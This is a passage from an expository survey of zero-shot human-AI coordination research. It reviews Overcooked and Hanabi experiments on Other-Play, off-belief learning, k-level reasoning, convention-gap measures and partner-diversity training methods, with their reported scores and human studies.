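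Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, go further and argue that most of the failures in the original kitchens happen because agents reach positions they never saw in training. They first use a variant of the cat-and-dog game to show that cross-play can fail even when there is no convention to agree on. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob could guess correctly with any Alice. But a Bob trained by self-play has seen only the few bulbs that his own Alice lights, and he fails with a stranger who prefers other buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

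To test the same idea in the kitchens, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play with added starting positions. To collect these positions, they paired the agents in the second group with one another and saved every tenth position from their games. Each agent in that group then practised from the saved positions. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. Every agent in both groups trained only with copies of itself. The table gives average scores.

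| Kitchen | Usual training, with own copy | Usual training, with other runs | Added positions, with own copy | Added positions, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the added positions nearly eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, which is strong evidence that the usual agents failed there because of unfamiliar positions. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, cross-play scores more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, so the conclusion that Overcooked poses little real coordination problem is somewhat stronger than the results support. The test was also favourable because the saved positions came from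 games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play.

A remaining clash of conventions is most plausible in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where most of the interaction depends on a few simple choices, such as which way to walk (*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, 2024). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which mainly proposes training across many kitchens, reports that separate self-play agents form distinct conventions in Overcooked. Not every difference between partners matters. In *Who Needs to Know?* (2023), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues give the example of driving, where you must know which side of the road other drivers use but can ignore exactly how they accelerate.

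The two explanations can also describe successive stages of one failure. Two cooks who prefer opposite directions meet in the ring, which is a clash of conventions. Neither has encountered the resulting standoff before, and neither has learned how to get out of it. Gessler and colleagues themselves suspect that the failures in this kitchen arise from having two equally good strategies. Practice from such positions teaches an agent to recover, but the clash still happens and wastes time.

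Their experiment involved no people, and success between agents doesn't guarantee success with people. In the first two rows of the table, self-play agents from different runs cooperate almost perfectly in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, but Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents fail with people in both kitchens. The runs may all share a habit that people don't have, such as ignoring the bottom pot. The best evidence that unseen positions matter with people is informal. When Gessler and colleagues played with the original agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents could still have made soup, but they stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, which no convention would call for.

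In the original kitchens both cooks see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which the recipe varies and only one cook may be able to see it. Self-play agents there invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and agents from other training runs misread these signals or stalled. In the simplest new kitchen, where the informed cook could give up points to reveal the recipe, agents averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with agents from other runs. Training from additional starting positions raised the score with agents from other runs only to −17. The same change raised that score from 36 to 112 in a kitchen where one cook could show the recipe by starting to cook it, since any partner would understand an onion in the pot in much the same way.

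## Which conventions do agents and people form in Hanabi, and why do they clash?

Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so much of what they do depends on how they interpret a partner's last action. This leaves far more room for private codes than in the original Overcooked kitchens, where conventions are mostly about who goes where. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports that a large part of the research on zero-shot coordination uses Hanabi.

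### How a hint can carry a second meaning

Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game, where the player to move and the next two are here called Ann, Ben and Cal. No red card has been played and the yellow stack has reached 2, so Ben could play his red 1 now, but his yellow 1 is useless. If Ann points out his 1s, he won't know which to play. If she points out his red card, he learns directly only that the card is red. But he can ask himself why Ann spent a token on it when she could have hinted Cal's blue 1 instead. The likely reason is that the red card is playable, so he plays it.

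Experienced players also use the finesse, which gets two cards played with one hint token. Cal also holds a red 2, and Ann tells him that this card is a 2. Cal will probably take it for the white 2, the only 2 that fits the table, and want to play it, which would be a mistake while the red stack is empty. Ben moves before Cal and can see the red 2. Ann's hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1 in a position that he and Ann would both think of, such as his newest card. He plays his newest card, and Cal's red 2 then fits.

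Players need to economize on hints. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, but would need 50 to name both the colour and the rank of 25 cards one at a time. Hints that apply to several cards at once make up only part of the difference.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the literal content of a hint "grounded information". From a hint of "green", a player learns that a card is green. If both players follow a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the player also learns that the card is playable. Bard and colleagues observe, informally, that beginners signal playable cards in their first game and play cards they know only in part. Some conventions therefore seem to come from reasoning about a partner's purpose, without prior agreement.

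### Codes that only a copy understands

Self-play can produce a code without any such reasoning. Suppose that early in training one copy happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner then earns a little more by playing its newest card after a blue hint, which makes the hint more rewarding to give. After enough rounds, a blue hint means "play your newest card", whatever colour that card is. In Hu and colleagues' Other-Play study, one agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

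Bard and colleagues published the first systematic results in 2019. They trained one agent on 20 billion steps of play, and it averaged 22.73 points with its own copy in two-player games, nearly as much as the best hand-written program. When they mixed learning agents from separate runs, the teams scored only slightly above zero. A stronger self-play agent, SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), later averaged 23.97 with its own copy and 2.52 with agents from other runs. The scoring rule exaggerates the failure, because three misplayed cards reduce a team's score to zero, but the agents do misplay those cards. Several methods now bring teams of agents from separate runs above 23 points by restricting which codes an agent can learn.

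### Training with relabelled copies

Where self-play maximizes the expected return J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play changes who sits in the second seat. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours, because the rules treat all colours alike. For a relabelling φ, the policy φ(π) plays exactly as π does but with the labels exchanged. If π uses blue to mean "play your newest card" and φ swaps blue with red, then φ(π) uses red. The agent trains to maximize

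average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Two facts show what this achieves. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so J(π₁, φ(π₂)) equals J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)) for any relabelling ψ, where ψφ means φ followed by ψ. And if φ is a random member of Φ, then ψφ is an equally random member, whatever ψ is. Averaging over both therefore gives

average over ψ and χ in Φ, drawn independently, of J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂))

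This is the expected return when two players assign the labels independently and at random. Two designers who run the same learning rule but can't agree on labels are in the same position.

This is why Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever in the lever game. A relabelling can swap the nine full-value levers with one another, but it can't move the 0.9 lever without changing the rewards.

To apply the idea in Hanabi, the training program gives each player its own random rearrangement of the colours in every game. Hu and colleagues found that this raised SAD's average score with agents from other training runs from 2.52 to 15.32, while its score with a copy of itself stayed at about 24. They also trained the agent, as an extra task, to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. This task alone raised the average to 17.65, and combining it with the colour rearrangement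 raised it to 22.07.

Relabelling the colours removes only the codes that depend on a particular colour. One of the Other-Play agents learned that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are rearranged. Relabelling also leaves codes based on rank in place, since a 1 and a 2 are not interchangeable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Other-Play agents nearly always hint the rank of a playable card. If the red stack has reached 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3, the agent hints "3" and expects the partner to play it.

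### Other-Play with twenty people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and the researchers told them nothing about either. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = .004).

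These averages count the cards played before a team lost its last life. Under the published rules, 9 of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent and 17 of the 20 with the self-play agent would have scored zero. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so it could cooperate with other runs of its own method, but it still failed with people.

The researchers call the results preliminary. They used one agent of each kind and one game per person, which is enough to show that this Other-Play agent was the better partner but not why. They downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project and trained the Other-Play agent themselves with several changes to the set-up, so the relabelling may not account for the whole difference. Other-Play scored roughly as well with people as a hand-written agent that Markus Eger and colleagues had designed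 for human partners, which averaged around 15 points in an earlier experiment.

### Off-belief learning, level by level

Off-belief learning interrupts the process that creates codes in the first place. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on how the partner behaves, and the partner's behaviour adapts to that meaning. Off-belief learning fixes the meaning beforehand. The learner interprets every past action as if a given policy π₀ had chosen it, but plans as if both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If h is what a player has seen so far, the value of its position is

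V(h) = average of V^π₁(s) over the possible states s, weighted by their probability given h if π₀ had played

Hu and colleagues first train a model to guess a player's hidden hand, assuming that π₀ produced the game so far. At each turn, the training program draws a hand from this model, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply with that hand, and uses the result to improve the policy. The researchers prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, only one π₁ can result, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy.

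At level 1, π₀ picks its moves at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so a hint conveys only its literal content. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on the facts. In the cat-and-dog game, it removes the wall and lets Bob look. In Hanabi, it knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays, and it averages 20.92 out of 25 points using grounded information alone.

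At level 2, the agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them. A level 1 agent shares facts that are worth acting on, so a hinted card is more likely to be playable. A partner that passes up an apparently good move probably has information against it. This resembles Ben's reasoning about his red card. Each higher level interprets actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them. The average score rises to 23.41 at level 2 and 24.10 at level 4, so conventions add about three points for these agents.

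K-level reasoning is an older idea from behavioural game theory, where experiments typically find that people reason one to three steps ahead about each other. Level 0 plays at random, and each later level learns a best response to the level below. Unlike an off-belief learning agent, a k-level agent also expects its partner to keep playing at the lower level. A level-1 agent's partner plays at random for the whole game, so the agent never learns to give a hint that needs a sensible reply.

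Cui and colleagues found that the order in which levels are trained matters a great deal. When they trained one level at a time, each level adapted to the quirks of the finished level below it. A level 5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but in about 20% of games with level 4 agents from other runs. Training all levels at once, so that each had a changing partner, reduced the failure rate with agents from other runs to 0.6%. The researchers also trained a final agent to play well with the whole set of levels.

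The table gives average scores from the off-belief and k-level papers. The last column is for games with a behavioural clone of players from the website Board Game Arena.

| Training method | With own copy | With other runs | With clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
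| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play beats the simplest k-level method by more than four points when agents from separate runs play together, but loses to it by about the same margin when they play with the clone. Compatibility with other runs is therefore a poor guide to compatibility with human habits. Off-belief learning achieves most of its improvement with the clone by level 2. Neither paper includes tests with real people, although Hu and colleagues think off-belief agents would probably do much better with them than Other-Play agents.

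### A wider set of relabellings

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and a complicated game may have no obvious ones. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead have each agent search for relabellings of what players see and do that turn any of the best self-play policies into another equally good one. These relabellings include the game's symmetries, but also others. Suppose two players earn a point at once by both choosing 0, or a point one step later by both choosing 1. Swapping 0 and 1 changes when the point arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the game, but it turns one winning convention into the other.

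In Hanabi, each agent's training began with six self-play policies and a search for relabellings that preserved their scores. The best 11 relabellings then replaced the colour rearrangements in Other-Play training. Agents from separate runs averaged 21.64 points together. With the same underlying learning algorithm, plain self-play averaged 4.02 and Other-Play with all 120 colour rearrangements averaged 8.61. That is far below Other-Play's 21.77 in the table above, so its success in Hanabi depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

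The method can also make agents much worse at playing with copies of themselves. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, their score with copies fell from about 162 to 28, while the average score between agents from separate training runs rose only from 6.74 to 15.8. Muglich and colleagues report no games with people.

### Measuring what conventions contribute

A low score with a new partner indicates that some convention has failed, but not which one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure conventions more directly. For each card a player plays, they calculate the probability that the play fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

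In their example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, namely one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, plus two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so playing the card fails with probability 5/8. Players who succeed at such plays more than 3/8 of the time are doing better than expected from the literal information alone.

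The researchers applied this to 425 two-player games played by 155 people on the website hanab.live, and to 1,000 games played by off-belief agents at each of five levels.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
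| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Level 1 agents play cards that are nearly safe on the literal evidence. Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier on that evidence but fail less often, and people play the ones that look riskiest.

Fukushima and colleagues show mathematically that, if the shuffle is fair and players use only what the game shows them, a gap means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond the literal content of the hints. It does not prove that the player understood a signal, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards is enough to produce a gap. A simple program that plays whatever card its partner has hinted reached a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner. The gap also does not measure skill, since level 5 averaged about 24 points per game and the people 18.5.

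The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 older games between people and three hand-written agents. With each agent, the cards people played had a predicted failure rate of about 40%. The actual rate was 14% with an agent that gave hints to prompt particular actions and interpreted people's hints the same way, but 34% with an agent that simply gave informative hints. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same people with different agents.

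People playing with these agents did especially badly when they played cards that no hint had touched. Of these plays, 84% failed, compared with a predicted 72%. Among human pairs on hanab.live, only 22% failed, compared with a predicted 69%. One possible reason is that people saw signals the agents were not sending, although some of these plays may have been guesses. The two groups of people also differed, and two participants made over half of the human plays with agents.

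### Hints that point to another card

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. The largest contribution to level 5's gap comes from immediately playing a card that the partner has just hinted by colour. A colour hint doesn't give the card's rank, so from the literal information alone, 41% of these plays by level 5 should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The gap was about 40 points for level 5 and 41 for people, and both treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card. Across the conventions they share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

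The remaining difference lies mostly in hints that touch one card to get the partner to play another from an agreed position. This is the two-player relative of the finesse. On 193 occasions, people played an untouched card right after a colour hint to a different card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays were expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. For all plays that followed a colour hint to another card, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates was 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of people's plays but only 0.28% of level 5's. A second collection of games from the same website showed the same pattern.

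Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint. Agents at each level take the meaning of a hint from the level below, and level 1 agents hint a card only to convey facts about it. If no partner responds to a hint by playing a card other than the one hinted, no agent has a reason to give a hint for that purpose, and agents at the next level have nothing to learn. This is an interpretation, since the researchers did not train an agent to use the move, but it fits the small gaps at every level, which give little reason to expect the move at level 6 or 7.

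The human players had learned the finesse beforehand rather than working it out during play. It is part of the H-Group conventions, which the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Pairs whose players had almost no recorded games, and only one together, still had a gap of 22.1 points, as we would expect if they already knew the same conventions. The measurements therefore describe trained players and probably overstate how much casual players read into a hint.

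Researchers can also easily lose rare conventions when they build a human proxy. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games. It kept the colour convention, but its gap after colour hints to another card was −5.7 points, which is within the margin of error of zero. The clone in the off-belief and k-level tests learned from more than 200,000 games and may have kept more of the rare conventions. Still, a good score with a clone is weak evidence that an agent can cooperate with players who use finesses.

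### Do partners reason as the algorithm does?

These methods work best when the partner was trained with the same method. Other-Play is the best rule for one designer if the other designer uses it too and neither can rely on labels. Off-belief learning needs a partner that starts from the same π₀ and stops at a similar level. Wolski and colleagues found that programming details hardly matter, but they tested this only with Other-Play agents, so the finding may not extend to off-belief learning.

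Changing the training method matters much more. Other-Play agents settle on rank hints to mean "play this", whereas agents trained at higher off-belief levels favour colour hints. In the off-belief paper, Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 points with an agent steered towards colour hints. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 21.78 with that same agent, but 14.46 with one that used rank hints. Each method removes many arbitrary codes, but its agents fairly reliably settle on a convention that the other method's agents misread.

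Even agents trained with off-belief learning clash if one infers more from a hint than the other used it to convey. Level 5 averaged 19.33 points when paired with level 1, less than the 21.09 that level 1 earned with a copy of itself. Level 5 treated level 1's colour hints as instructions to play, and 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with about 1% when level 5 played with its own copy. Levels 2 to 5 cooperated well with each other, so the serious mismatch was between agents that use conventions and level 1, which uses none.

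People can also coordinate using knowledge they share from outside the game. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York City if you couldn't contact each other. The problem gives no reason to prefer any place, but some places stand out to anyone who knows the city, and each friend can expect the other to think of them. Schelling called such answers focal points. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied them experimentally in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). Hu and colleagues explain in the Other-Play paper that focal points depend on labels that have meaning because of a shared past, and that zero-shot coordination excludes such labels by definition.

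That exclusion makes sense for two programs whose designers have never spoken, but with a person it discards usable information, as a variant of the lever game shows. Two players each choose between two identical levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If their first choices match, they can match again by both staying or both switching. Muglich and colleagues point out that no relabelling of the levers turns one plan into the other, so Other-Play doesn't favour either, and separate runs may produce different plans. Most people would presumably stay with the lever that had just worked.

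Ignoring the names of the colours probably does little harm in Hanabi itself. The H-Group rules that Fukushima and Puphal describe concern which cards to play, which to save and when a hint refers to another card, and none of these depends on a particular colour. The agents lack the rest of the system, which people learned from one another. Hu and colleagues name two further gaps between off-belief learning and human play: people discard predictably, and they can adapt to a partner or introduce a convention during a game.

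An agent that knew the H-Group system would play better with the hanab.live players, but it might do worse at the board game club. A newcomer who hints a 2 may mean only that the card is a 2, and a partner who knows the finesse could mistake the hint for one and play the wrong card.

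## Can varied training partners and tasks replace human data?

Agents from separate self-play runs develop different habits, so they cooperate poorly with each other. Those differences also make them useful as varied training partners, which designers can produce easily. An agent that has practised with enough of them may also be able to cooperate with a person, without anyone having to record human games.

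### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in Overcooked. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

1. The training program trains 32 partners by ordinary self-play, each from a different random seed. It saves every partner at three levels of skill: before any training, at about half of its final reward, and at the end.
2. The program freezes these 96 saved partners so that they stop learning. A new agent then trains by playing with partners picked at random from the collection.

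The new agent's partners don't adjust to it as they would in ordinary self-play, so it has to do all the adjusting. Its network keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can learn to respond to what a particular partner is doing. For instance, when two cooks meet head-on, they can pass on the left or the right, and a good agent follows its partner's lead. Partners trained from different seeds have different conventions, and the early versions have little skill. The method therefore assumes that people differ in convention and skill but all try to earn the game's reward.

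The researchers tested what each kind of variety contributed by leaving out the early versions, giving the partners different network designs, or doing both. The table shows average deliveries per game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | No early versions | Varied networks | Varied networks, no early versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
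| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without early versions of its partners, the agent still practised with 32 fully trained partners from separate runs, but it delivered less than half as many soups with the human proxy. Partners with different conventions were not enough when all of them were experts. Including the early versions requires no extra training, since every partner passes through them. Increasing the number of runs from four to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 runs gave only 10.8.

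Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a series of different agents and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a cloned human model (p < .001 for each). The version trained without early partners again did much worse. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others, though only narrowly to the one trained with the clone (p = .047). The analysis accounted for each person playing many games, so these p-values are more trustworthy than those of Carroll and colleagues.

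The agents' play suggests why. People stood still for much of the game, which fully trained self-play partners rarely do, but training with early versions of partners had prepared the Fictitious Co-Play agent for this. It also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The comparison with human data was uneven, however. The cloned model learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen and was the only training partner for its agent, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96 partners. The study shows that training with many simulated partners can work better than training with one rough model of human play, but not how it would compare with training on many good ones.

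### Rewarding partners for being different

Random seeds produce variety only by accident, and Strouse and colleagues accept that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large population. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward variety directly. They average the action probabilities of all n partners in a given position s,

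π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a|s)

and add a bonus to the game's reward for the entropy of this average, a measure of how unpredictable an action drawn from it would be. If two partners both always turn left, the entropy is zero. If one always turns left and the other always right, the average is half and half, and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. But two partners that each toss a coin earn the same bonus, so the method encourages random play as well as distinct conventions. In the researchers' recordings, one partner trained with the bonus dropped onions in random places. That may be useful practice for playing with a beginner.

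The new agent also trains with difficult partners more often than with easy ones. If it trained with them all equally often, it could earn a good average score by doing very well with the easy partners and poorly with the difficult ones.

When paired with the human proxy, the resulting agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, using five seeds to Fictitious Co-Play's ten. In tests with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, it had the highest average score and did about as well as pairs of people. However, Zhao and colleagues reused scores Carroll and colleagues had collected earlier for plain self-play and for a jointly trained population, so differences between the two groups of participants could account for part of that lead. In Coordination Ring, the new agent carried soup in either direction depending on where the person stood, which the older self-play agent had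 not learned to do.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that if some partner in the population plays enough like a given person, the agent's score with that person can't fall far below its score with that partner. The method therefore assumes that a varied enough population will include a close match for most human behaviour.

### Penalizing conventions that work together

Partners can act differently without affecting how well they cooperate. Two cooks, for example, may take different routes to the same counter and still work together perfectly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore measures difference by the score. If players from two conventions score well together, the conventions are too similar for both to be worth keeping.

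Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Each new convention π maximizes

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M(π, π*)

J(π, π) is the score of policy π with a copy of itself, and π* is the earlier convention it works best with. The second term penalizes π for scoring well with π*, and α and β weight the extra terms.

With the penalty alone, an agent can cheat by learning a secret handshake to recognize its own copy. It then scores badly with other conventions, as the penalty requires, although it cooks in much the same way as they do. For example, it might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its own copy picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If another partner leaves the plate where it is, the agent does not cooperate.

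The last term, M, removes the incentive to sabotage a game after a failed handshake. The program begins some games with a random mixture of moves from the old and new conventions, then switches without warning to two copies of the new agent, which earn the normal reward from there. An agent that sabotages the game may now lose points itself. In a small test game, two players try to land on the same spot on a beam, and stepping off the beam ends the game with a large loss. A player stepped off in 16% of games between conventions without M, and in none with it.

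For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent to imitate all of them. In a study with 25 people, teams with this agent averaged 3.68 soups per game in Coordination Ring, versus 2.48 when the conventions came from the penalty alone and 2.08 with a self-play agent. Eight other people averaged 3.25 with a human expert, but that group is very small and the difference from the agent's score was barely significant (p = .045). The study did not include Fictitious Co-Play or maximum-entropy agents.

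CoMeDi assumes that people differ mainly in which workable convention they follow, and it deals less with people who play badly. In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and relied on the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still, because no convention in its training had produced that situation. The agent also had no memory, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke a rhythm they had established.

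### Partners with private likes and dislikes

All these partners learn to maximize the game's own reward, even if some stop learning early. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can cause a failure in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup, so the agent trained with them did too. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent adds an onion, and the mixed soup earns no reward.

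Hidden-utility self-play gives simulated partners tastes of their own. The designer lists events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the program draws a random weight for each event. One player then maximizes the weighted sum

w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

while the other maximizes the game's reward. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes, for instance, will keep fetching them even when onion soup would score more. The program drops partners whose event counts are too similar to those of others. Half of the final population consists of these partners and half of maximum-entropy partners, and the agent trains with all of them to maximize the game's reward.

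Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some private reward. This guarantees little by itself, since a private reward that is always zero makes every way of playing equally good. In practice, the method depends on whether the designer's list of events includes what people care about. It also assumes that people differ in their stable preferences for recognizable events.

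The effect is clearest with a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes into pots. With this partner in Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent averaged 278 points, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play and 20 for maximum-entropy training.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely with the agents and ranked them by how helpful they were, then tried to score as much as possible. They preferred the hidden-utility agent by a clear margin. During the scoring games, the results depended on how much choice the kitchen offered:

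- In two of the three onion-only kitchens, all the agents scored about the same. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent did better and passed more onions across the middle counter.
- In Distant Tomato, it correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average. The other agents never did. With people who preferred onions it scored 340, within the range of 325 to 344 for the others, so learning to accommodate tomatoes cost it little.
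- In Many Orders, a new kitchen with three pots, it scored 383, and the others scored between 317 and 324. It took far more soups from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly ignored.

The study had 60 people across five kitchens, so each group was small. Yu and colleagues also designed the two tomato kitchens, so these results show that differences in preference can matter, but not how often they do.

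Their paper also shows that a new method can rank above an old one simply because its designers trained it more thoroughly. When they reimplemented the older methods with more training and a larger population, Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training scored between 93 and 111 with the human proxy in Counter Circuit, up from a previous best of about 55.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

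A self-play agent that always plays in one kitchen can memorize a routine, like the fixed sequence of right, down, interact that Carroll and colleagues saw in Cramped Room. That routine is useless if the serving counter keeps moving. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps self-play but trains the agent in a stream of different kitchens. Its generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, sometimes adds extras, and rotates the result. The software can run 10 million training steps per minute on a single graphics processor.

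This approach assumes that training in many kitchens also teaches an agent to work with different people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which introduced Cross-Environment Co-Play, reports that Jha and colleagues' agents generalized to human partners even though they had trained only with copies of themselves. Adding varied partners to varied kitchens had not worked well in that earlier project, and Cross-Environment Co-Play was designed to fix this.

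The first test of where varied environments fall short used a simple foraging task, in which two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goals, by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, failed when the goals moved. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions coped with new ones, but its score dropped when it was paired with an agent from another training run. With both new positions and a new partner, it earned about half as much as an agent trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play.

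The reason is probably the same as in the A-or-B game. Neither goal is better in any layout, so moving the goals doesn't help the agent predict which one a stranger will choose. An agent could learn a rule such as "take the upper goal", which works in every layout when it plays with its own copy but fails with a partner who has learned to take the lower one.

Cross-Environment Co-Play has the same two stages as Fictitious Co-Play, but every player trains across the generated kitchens. In Overcooked, the partners came from six self-play runs, each saved early, midway and late in training. These partners settled on different conventions despite the varied kitchens. For instance, in one position in Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

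The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. Since that depends partly on what the partner does next, the agent had to learn something about its partner. Agents trained without this extra task did clearly worse in cross-play. The researchers could also estimate a partner's level of training from the agent's internal activity, and the estimate improved as the game went on. In games with people, the same estimate loosely matched how much experience of Overcooked the players reported. In Coordination Ring, one agent adapted to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a weak partner it used the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

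In the human study, 73 people played a 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Teams with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly more than teams with any of the others, which included Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy, CoMeDi and cross-environment agents. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Neither it nor the cross-environment agent had trained in the test kitchens, while the other four had. This is the strongest evidence that varied tasks and varied partners are worth combining. But the study used only two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the generator had used the walls of both, so they were not entirely new to the agent.

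CoMeDi's partners differed most from one another in how they acted in the same position, with an average of 0.43, and Cross-Environment Co-Play's differed least, with 0.30. More variety in actions evidently doesn't guarantee better cooperation with people, although these methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of variety.

### Blocking the usual way of playing

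A designer can also get varied partners from a single kitchen by making some situations costly for them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, published in May 2026, choose a position from earlier games and penalize the partner for coming close to it. The partner's reward falls by

α / (d + ε)

where d is the distance between the current position and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns a detour. Blocking a different position produces a different detour. If blocking a position ruins the partner's play, as when it can no longer pick up a plate, the program gradually uses that position less often.

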